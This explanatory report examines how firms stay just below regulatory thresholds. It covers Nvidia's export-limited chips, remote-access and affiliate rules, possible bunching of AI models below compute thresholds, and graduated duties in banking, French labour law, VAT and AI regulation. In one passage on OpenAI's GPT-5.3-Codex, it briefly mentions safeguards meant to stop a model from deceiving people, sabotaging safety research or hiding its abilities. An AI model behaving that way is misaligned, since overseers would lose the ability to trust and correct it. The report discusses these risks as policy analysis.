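Chip companies have kept products under a threshold. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed several products to fit just below US export limits and said so openly. No public evidence shows that a developer deliberately kept an AI model below a legal threshold. Critics have accused developers of using a convenient label or reading of the rules to avoid safety duties, but nobody has documented that motive.

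### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more;
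- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by the bit length lets officials compare chips that work at different levels of precision. A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, met both conditions almost exactly, so BIS probably set the limits with that chip in mind. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100. The figures below come from the chips' published specifications.

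| Chip | Speed × bit length | Data exchange, gigabytes a second | Licence needed for China in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to fall short on only one, and the H800 could run at more than three times the limit on computing speed. Nvidia's design was deliberate and is documented, since the company told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and that customers couldn't program it to exceed the limit.

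Slower data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. But DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips busy while data moved between them. V3 performed about as well as some leading American models.

### Counting something else

By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips outside its controls were nearly as useful for training AI as the controlled ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition and based the limits on two other measures.

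*Total processing performance* is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length. Specifications usually count each step as two operations already, so the calculation is just the advertised speed times the bit length. BIS ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. For the H100 and the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China after the new rule, the totals are:

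- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824;
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368.

*Performance density* is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. Both chips have about 814 square millimetres of this silicon, so the H100's density is 19.4 and the H20's is 2.9.

BIS added a density limit to stop customers from buying many small chips that together match the performance of a restricted one. If Nvidia divided the H100's design into four chips, each would have a total processing performance of 3,956, below the limit of 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. The density limit therefore serves the same purpose as an aggregation rule, without requiring anyone to count a customer's chips. However, it applies only to chips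 with a total processing performance of at least 1,600. Dividing the design into ten chips of 1,582 each would avoid it, although the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

The 2023 rule had two tiers for data-centre chips. The most powerful chips needed a licence. Exporters could sell chips in the lower tier to China if they notified BIS first and it didn't object. The lower tier began at a total processing performance of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then prepared three chips for China that fell just outside the lower tier.

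| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Limit it stays just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Performance of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.3 | Performance of 1,600 |

It is very unlikely that three chips landed just below three different limits by coincidence. Nvidia also adjusted a gaming card. The rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their total processing performance was below 4,800. The RTX 4090's was about 5,280, so Nvidia sold Chinese gamers a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,710.

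### Compliance or a loophole?

Nvidia could fairly call this compliance. BIS had published the limits and told exporters to use manufacturers' own figures. BIS also said it wanted to focus on cutting-edge technology without unduly interfering with trade, which implies it meant to leave weaker chips on sale. Nvidia didn't hide what the chips could do, and its customers got less than they would have with an H100.

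The other way to describe this is that Nvidia defeated the rule's purpose. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, but the H800 gave Chinese developers much of that ability. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could use it for AI, she would restrict the chip the next day.

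Both descriptions fit the A800 and H800, which were legal and didn't reduce calculating speed. The H20 is a harder case. A buyer would need almost seven of them to match one H100's processing performance, so the 2023 rule largely achieved its aim for training. But the H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. Generating a model's answers involves spending much of the time reading the model's parameters from memory, so an H20 can outperform an H100 at some of this work. BIS hadn't included memory speed in its threshold, so Nvidia was free to increase it.

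### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, even though the chip was below the published limits. This was much like designating a firm that is below a size threshold. The requirement stopped future sales but didn't affect the chips Nvidia had already delivered.

The government allowed some H20 shipments again in August 2025, according to Nvidia's account in Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

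In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption against such sales with a case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. A company that can get a licence to sell the H200 has much less reason to design another chip like the H20.

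The licences didn't guarantee sales, because Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from the H200's product family for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't explain why.

### Renting chips abroad

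A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on one in Malaysia and sending its data there. BIS knew from press reports in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and asked for advice on further rules. It issued a rule about remote access on 16 November 2026.

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to a total processing performance of more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s. At half their top speed, they would need about ten months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

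10^25 ÷ (750 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7 × 10^7 seconds.

The rule counts chips across linked data centres, so an operator can't get under the threshold by dividing its chips among connected buildings. As described, it doesn't add up chips in unconnected data centres, so a Chinese developer might rent 700 chips from each of four independent operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips need fast links, but it could serve customers or train four smaller models. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Operators will have to check that customers who claim this exemption aren't training something else.

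Some companies may have broken the earlier rules outright. US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, for possible export violations. *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, says that officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The allegation is unproven, and it concerns evasion rather than a product designed to comply.

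### Companies half owned by listed ones

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. Until 2025, those restrictions generally didn't cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless it was also listed, so a listed company could try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

BIS published the *Affiliates Rule* on 30 September 2025 to close this gap. It extended the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% would reach the threshold. The rule also applies the threshold at each level of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of one firm, which owns 60% of another, the rule covers both, although the listed company's indirect share of the second is only 36%.

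The test depends on ownership, not control. A listed company could own 49% of a firm and appoint its whole board without automatically bringing the firm under the rule. BIS leaves much of the ownership checking to exporters. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence.

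The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule is therefore still suspended in December 2026, and listed companies have had more than a year to reduce their stakes. The suspension probably matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because the October 2023 rule already restricts sales of those chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate.

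### Are models bunching below the compute lines?

For models, the closest equivalent to the H20 would be one whose developer stopped training just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid legal duties. Epoch AI estimates how much training compute many models used. Two well-known models come out a little below the EU threshold:

- Meta's Llama 3 70B: 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B: 6 × 7.27 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

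It is only conjecture that the threshold influenced either company, and there are better explanations. Both had released models of about the same size in 2023, before EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act. Meta also released a larger Llama model three months after the 70B version, and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it.

A statistical test for bunching wouldn't work with the public data. Suppose 40 models would normally be spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. About two would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25. If five developers each trimmed one larger model to fit into that range, an analyst with exact figures would find seven there and have good reason to investigate.

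But Epoch infers many of its figures from clues such as the number of chips a company owned. Even estimates it labels as confident can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. Errors of that size would scatter the five trimmed models on both sides of the threshold and leave, on average, fewer than one in the narrow range. The analyst would expect to see about three models there instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test at 10^26 would be even harder, because fewer models have come near that threshold.

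The European Commission could learn more from providers' records, such as emails in which managers discussed stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The leading developers have little reason to stay under the 10^25 threshold, since they train models far above it and would lose much more by holding back than by complying. A smaller developer just above the threshold would gain more from staying under it, but its model would attract less attention.

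### What counts as a frontier release?

Developers have also disagreed with critics about whether a release was important enough to need a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a *system card*, the report on testing and safeguards that it usually publishes with a major model. The company told TechCrunch that it wouldn't publish one because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and so needed no system card, was debatable. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, against 33.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI later said that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways to interact with a model and wasn't more intelligent than its o3 model. This is a reasonable argument if the card's purpose is to describe new dangers, although OpenAI hadn't fully released o3 when GPT-4.1 came out. It is documented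 that OpenAI published no card, but the idea that it chose the label to avoid writing one is conjecture. Neither the EU's duties nor California's law applied at the time.

A similar question arose over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 but published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was "experimental". A group of British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a voluntary commitment to be open about safety tests. Google said it was keeping its public commitments. If a company's duties begin only at full release, it has a reason to keep calling a widely used model experimental.

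The February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex involved a California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a programming model that can carry out long tasks with tools. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" for cyberattacks, so the company didn't avoid the capability threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards that its framework required at that level.

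According to Fortune (2026), these safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with *long-range autonomy*, roughly the ability to work alone for a long time. On that reading, a model can avoid the safeguards by failing to meet one condition, which is how the H800 avoided the 2022 chip rule.

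The violation is only alleged, and nothing in the complaint shows that OpenAI limited the model's autonomy to avoid the safeguards. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may have complied if the report only explained what the framework already meant, but if the report changed that meaning, SB 53's rule on revised frameworks may also have applied.

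## Would graduated obligations remove the incentive to stay under a line?

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just short of an export limit because a chip slightly above the limit would have faced the whole restriction. *Graduated obligations* rise in small steps or continuously, so crossing any one line adds only a small burden. They can greatly reduce holding back, but they leave most of the incentive to split.

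### The same duty, spread out

In the worked example, each unit of size earns a firm 10 a year, and a duty costing 150 begins above size 100. Firms with natural sizes between 100 and 115 do better to stop at 100. Suppose the notch is replaced with a kink, so that the duty costs 5 for each unit from 100 to 130. A firm of 110 then pays 50, and any firm of 130 or more pays the full 150. Each added unit in this range earns a firm 10 and costs it 5, so no firm gains by staying below its natural size.

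The range must be at least 15 units wide, the same width as the original band. If the 150 built up over only 10 units, each unit would cost 15 and earn 10, and firms of up to 115 would still stop at 100. Even with a range of 30, each unit would cost 5, so a firm whose next unit would earn less than that would stop growing.

A gradual duty doesn't have to reduce total compliance. If there are 100 firms at each unit of size, then under the single line the 1,500 firms between 115 and 130 spend 150 each, while the 1,500 that would otherwise be between 100 and 115 stay at 100 and spend nothing. Under the gradual duty, the 3,000 firms spend an average of 75 each. Total spending is 225,000 either way, because the range is centred on 115, but under the gradual duty no firm gives up growth.

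If the duty can't rise continuously, lawmakers could raise its cost in five steps of 30, at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. A firm of natural size 102 would earn 20 from its last two units and pay 30 for them, so it would stop at 100. Any firm whose natural size is less than 3 units above a step would likewise stop at that step, and the five bands of 3 units add up to the original band of 15. But no firm would avoid more than 30 at a time or give up more than 3 units. No firm would reorganise to save 30 if doing so cost 50.

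| | One line, 150 at 100 | 5 per unit from 100 to 130 | Five steps of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sizes that hold back, ignoring splitting | 100 to 115 | None | 3 units above each step |
| Total size given up | 11,250 | 0 | 2,250 |
| Yearly duty for a firm of 145 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| What that firm saves by splitting in two | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Natural sizes for which splitting is cheapest | 106 to 209 | 112 to 218 | 120 to 223 |

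### Why the firm of 145 still splits

The firm of 145 owes 150 under all three schedules, and it can still avoid this by spending 60 to split into firms of 72 and 73. Graduation makes splitting unattractive for some firms just above 100, but makes it worthwhile for some firms above 209, because their halves now face only a small duty. The range of firms that gain by splitting is about as wide as before.

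Splitting saves money because each company's first 100 units are exempt. A duty that cost 1 for every unit, from the first, would cost the 145-unit firm 145 whether or not it split. But it would also apply to every corner shop, and lawmakers usually set a threshold to avoid that.

An aggregation rule solves the problem without burdening small firms. If officials add the two halves together, the owner owes 150 and has wasted 60 on the split. Lawmakers therefore need an aggregation rule for a gradual schedule as much as for a single line.

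### Four tools that people call smoothing

Lawmakers have several ways to soften a threshold, and they deal with different problems.

| Tool | What changes | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | How much the burden jumps | Holding back just below a line | Splitting |
| Averaging over time | The period that officials measure | Brief cuts on the measuring day | Splitting and permanent holding back |
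| Delayed entry | When the duty starts after a firm crosses | Firms whose size fluctuates | The full jump, later |
| Indexing | Where the line is | Firms that cross only because of inflation or economic growth | The full jump, at a higher number |

Indexing moves a threshold but leaves an abrupt increase in obligations at the new line. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that tying US bank thresholds to nominal GDP would raise them by 41.8% and take five banks out of the category that begins at $250 billion.

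In June 2026, two banking associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise and index the thresholds urgently, saying this would give it time to consider further changes to mitigate cliff effects (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds*, 2026). Banks understandably want indexing first, since it lightens their rules in a growing economy, while smaller steps can increase some banks' obligations.

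### Narrower steps for the largest US banks

The Federal Reserve's proposed *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) would use smaller steps, averaging and indexing to change the capital surcharge on the eight US banks that matter most to the global financial system. A bank's surcharge depends on a score based on its size, its links to other financial firms and similar measures. The surcharge now rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score. Under the proposal, it would rise by a tenth of a percentage point for every 20 points.

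Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, meaning assets adjusted for how risky they are.

| Score | Surcharge now | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 329 | 1.5%, or $15 billion | 1.7%, or $17 billion |
| 330 | 2.0%, or $20 billion | 1.8%, or $18 billion |

One more point of score now raises this bank's capital requirement by $5 billion, and under the proposal it would raise it by $1 billion. The bank at 329 would have to hold $2 billion more than it does today, so it would lose much of the benefit of staying below the line. The Fed says it has seen scores cluster near the top of these bands, especially at the end of the year.

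The timing matters because most parts of the score depend on a bank's position on 31 December. Research cited by the Federal Reserve found that the largest US banks cut their derivatives at year end by more than other banks did. If a bank could take 20 points off its score by shrinking its derivatives business for one day, that could move it down a whole step today. If the Fed averaged the figure over about 250 business days, the same one-day cut would lower the score by less than a tenth of a point.

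The proposal uses daily averages for derivatives, traded securities, and assets and liabilities involving other financial firms. It uses monthly values for items that are harder to adjust quickly or more expensive to calculate, such as claims on foreign customers. A bank could still trim those items on twelve days a year, though with more difficulty.

Two cliffs would remain. A bank enters the system when a separate international score reaches 130, and it must then hold extra capital of at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which is $10 billion for a bank with $1 trillion in such assets. The Fed would also keep the 100-point bands in the international method, so that its rules match those of other countries. A bank must meet the larger of the two surcharges, so the old steps would still matter when the international method gives the higher figure.

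The proposal also reduces the surcharge, which is a separate decision from smoothing it. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) gives a projected fall in the average from 2.7% to 2.3%. The fall comes from changes other than the narrower bands, which aren't meant to lower the average. These changes include a one-time cut to the numbers used to turn a bank's activities into a score. The Fed would then adjust those numbers every year for nominal GDP.

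Schroeder (2026) reports in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* that Fed governor Michael Barr called the surcharge changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the banks would need about $60 billion less capital. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), writing for the large banks' lobby group in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, argue that economic growth alone has raised surcharges and that the Fed would correct only part of the increase. A lawmaker could agree with Barr about the amount of capital and still prefer a surcharge that rises in five small steps rather than one large one.

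The rule wasn't final in early December 2026, so nobody can yet check whether the clusters shrink. Fed vice chair Michelle Bowman said on 1 December that she expected to finish the measures soon, according to EconoTimes. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that bankers and lawyers no longer expect large changes to the text.

### Five years above the line in France

Under France's 2019 PACTE law, many duties tied to headcount begin only after a firm has reached the threshold for five calendar years in a row. OPCO EP's *Franchissement du seuil de 11 salariés* gives the example of a firm that grows to 11 employees and keeps paying the small-firm training levy, 0.55% of payroll, for five more years. The general rate for larger firms is 1%, so a firm with a payroll of €400,000 saves €1,800 a year.

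The delay makes crossing less costly for a firm that expects to stay above the line. If the duty in the worked example lasted forever and the firm discounted future costs at 5% a year, a five-year delay would cut the duty's present cost by about a fifth. The full 150 would still take effect all at once in the sixth year.

Soulier Avocats' *Loi Pacte quelles implications en droit du travail* explains that a single year below the threshold also resets the count to zero. Bouillon, Bricout and colleagues, members of parliament, wrote in an amendment that the government wanted to protect firms whose headcount fluctuates. They proposed requiring three years below the line before a reset. El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher (2019) warned in *Amendement no 520* that the reset would encourage firms to plan their avoidance over several years, and proposed shortening the five years to three. They didn't move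 the amendment when it came up for debate.

The worked example shows why they were worried. A firm that shrinks to 100 every fifth year never owes the duty, so each year it shrinks saves it 5 × 150 = 750. It loses 10 for each unit it gives up that year, so shrinking is profitable for any firm with a natural size below 175.

| When the duty begins | Holding back pays up to size |
|---|---|
| At once | 115 |
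| After five years above the line, with a reset after one year below | 175 |
| After three years above, with a reset after one year below | 145 |
| After five years above, with a reset after three years below | 135 |
| When the five-year average exceeds 100 | 115 |

These figures assume that a firm can shrink for a year and grow back at no cost. A firm of 170 couldn't realistically do that, and a French employer with 80 staff won't dismiss 31 of them for a year to avoid sharing profits. But an employer with 51 staff could leave two jobs vacant, and one willing to misreport its headcount would need to do so only once every five years.

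Averaging over five years would prevent one year slightly below the line from restarting the count, because four years well above it would outweigh that year. An amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website proposed this for profit-sharing, replacing five "consecutive" years with five years "on average".

The PACTE law also made some steps larger. Option Finance's *Décryptage des mesures sociales de la loi Pacte* (2019) describes how the law grouped thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees and moved several duties from 20 employees to 50. Firms have fewer thresholds to track, but more duties now begin at 50. France had previously phased in a local transport levy for firms that outgrew the exemption, charging them nothing for three years, then a quarter, half and three-quarters of the normal amount. According to LégiSocial, that scheme ended for new cases in January 2020, when the five-year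 delay replaced it.

Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif ?*, describe the law as an attempt to soften the thresholds' effect on growth. It is too early to say how well the delay works, because the new count started in 2020 and firms couldn't complete five years until about the end of 2024. The pandemic also disrupted hiring during that period. Researchers now need to see whether firms that have been above 50 employees for four years report 49 in the fifth.

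### Sales tax and mid-sized companies

The UK government asked for views in 2018 on smoothing VAT registration, but kept the single threshold. Gradual relief may need to cover a wide range of sales. A hairdresser whose sales rise from £90,000 to £91,000 must register. If she can't raise her prices, she owes about £15,200 a year in VAT, less the small amount she can reclaim. Suppose the government gave her relief for her whole VAT bill at £90,000, and the share it covered shrank steadily to nothing at £120,000. At £91,000 she would owe only about £500, but she would lose 50p of each extra pound of sales at the start of the range and 83p at the end. If the relief lasted until £180,000, she would lose 17p at the start and 50p at the end, but the government would have to give relief to many more businesses.

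From 2004, Finland gave businesses with sales between €8,500 and €22,500 VAT relief that shrank as their sales grew. The economists Jarkko Harju, Tuomas Matikka and Timo Rauhanen found that firms kept bunching below €8,500, and attributed this mainly to paperwork. The relief phased the tax in gradually, but a business still had to start filing VAT returns as soon as it crossed the threshold. This is the most useful evidence so far on graduated duties, though Finland's threshold was so low that paperwork probably mattered more there than it would for a British business with ten times the sales.

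The European Commission has taken another approach with its *small mid-cap* category, which it defined in May 2025. These companies have fewer than 750 employees but are too large to count as small or medium-sized, a category generally limited to companies with fewer than 250. The Commission wants to give them some of the reliefs that smaller companies get. Giving them part of a relief splits one large cliff into two smaller ones, but giving them all of it just moves the cliff from 250 employees to 750, as the Commission's proposal on keeping records about personal data would do.

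### What gets worse

A schedule with many steps is harder to understand than a single line. Marsh (2025), in *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?*, warns that more precise rules for banks can be opaque, require new data and provoke disputes with supervisors. He compares a simple definition of a community bank, based on having under $10 billion in assets, with a detailed definition based on where and how a bank does business. The two definitions differed by about 2,000 banks in the 1980s but by only 204 in recent data, so the extra detail now changes little.

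But his objection mostly applies to rules that use several measures. Dividing the same quantity into five steps requires no new data, and a firm that knows its size can look up its duty in a table. The Fed's surcharge is complicated because its score combines ten measures, and narrower bands don't add to the complexity.

More steps create more lines to argue about. With a single line at 100, a firm of 122 has no reason to claim to be 120. With five steps, it would save 30 by doing so. Less would be at stake in each dispute, but there could be more disputes.

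A continuous schedule makes misreporting harder to find. With a single threshold, firms that lie about their size all claim to be just below 100, so inspectors and statisticians know where to look. If each unit costs 5 instead, any firm between 100 and 130 can save 15 by hiding three units. Those small lies would spread across the range and leave no spike. In France, a spike at 49 employees led economists to compare two sets of records. A gradual duty might have hidden the problem.

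Firms just above the line may also do too little to be useful. If an inspection has to cost 150 to find anything, a firm of 101 that spends 5 on one wastes its money. Lawmakers could start the range lower, so the duty rises from 70 and reaches its full amount at 100. Every firm above 100 would then bear the full 150, but 3,000 smaller firms would have duties they don't have now.

### Duties that can't be divided

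Some duties, such as setting up a works council or sending a notification, can't be done in part, but lawmakers can still spread them in two ways.

One way is to start different duties at different sizes. Suppose the 150 consists of an inspection costing 50 and an audit costing 100. If the inspection starts at 100 and the audit at 120, firms that would otherwise grow to within 5 units above the first line, or 10 above the second, stay under that line instead. The affected range is still 15 units, but no firm can avoid more than 100 by staying under a single line. US banking law already does some of this. Labonte and Perkins list stricter auditing and governance rules at $500 million and $1 billion in assets, the loss of simpler quarterly reports at $5 billion, and several other duties at $10 billion.

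The other way is to choose firms at random. Officials could audit no firms at size 100, a third of those at 110 and all at 130 or above. Every audit would cost the full 150, but a firm of 110 would pay an average of 50 a year, as under the continuous schedule. Random selection suits inspections better than permanent duties, since nobody would want to set up a works council one year and abolish it the next. Some firms would also resent paying 150 when an identical competitor paid nothing.

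### Graduated duties for AI developers

California's SB 53 already has two tiers, with heavier duties for frontier developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million. That threshold is a notch, but it probably leads few companies to limit their revenue. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It would gain by staying at $500 million only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $525 million. A developer that doubles its revenue every year would grow through that range in less than a month.

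A better reason to add steps is that a developer with $501 million in revenue has the same duties as one with $50 billion. Some of those duties are much easier to scale with size or danger than others.

| Duty | Can it be scaled? | Possible design |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying officials of a model | No | A single low line, since a notice is cheap |
| Reporting a serious incident | No | The same rule for everyone covered |
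| Testing for dangerous abilities | Yes | More days and more independent testers for larger models |
| Outside audit | Yes | A basic check at first, then a full review of the evidence |
| Regular risk reports | Yes | Once a year at first, then every three months |
| Securing model weights | Only in large steps | A complete set of protections for each level of danger |

Notification can't be divided, but it doesn't need to be, because a cheap duty gives firms little reason to stay under the line. If a notice costs a firm in the worked example 2 instead of 150, the firm gains from holding back only within a band a fifth of a unit wide. Lawmakers can therefore put the notification line well below the lines for expensive duties. Officials would also learn about models before those models approached the heavier tiers, which would make it easier to spot a group of medium-sized models from one company.

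Testing requirements are easy to scale with compute. A law could require 20 days of independent testing for a model trained with just over 10^26 operations and another 20 for each doubling of compute, so a model trained with 4 × 10^26 would need 60. If a day of testing costs $10,000, a developer that stopped just short of a step would save at most $200,000, which is little compared with the cost of training. A legislature should still set a minimum long enough for testers to find problems, since two days of testing might miss them and still produce a reassuring report.

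Random audits would work less well for AI than for ordinary companies because there are so few large developers. If five developers each had a one-in-three chance of an audit, there would be a 13% chance that officials audited none of them that year. Auditing every developer and varying the depth would be better.

Security is the hardest duty to graduate. A thief needs only one way in, so half the protections may give much less than half the safety. RAND, a research organisation, has described five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Lawmakers could use such levels as steps, but each is a costly package that a developer must have in place before a thief tries to take the model. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, it makes more sense to impose the full security duty at a single threshold, backed by an aggregation rule and a power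 to designate models below it.

Delayed entry suits AI even less. A developer that first crossed a threshold when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would still be exempt in December 2026 under a French-style rule.

A graduated schedule based on compute would also share compute's weakness as a measure of danger. A distilled student model could fall at or below the bottom of the schedule even if it could do most of what its teacher could. Lawmakers could let a poor safety test result move a model up the schedule regardless of its compute. Developers would then have a reason to make their tests less demanding, so independent testers would have to run them.
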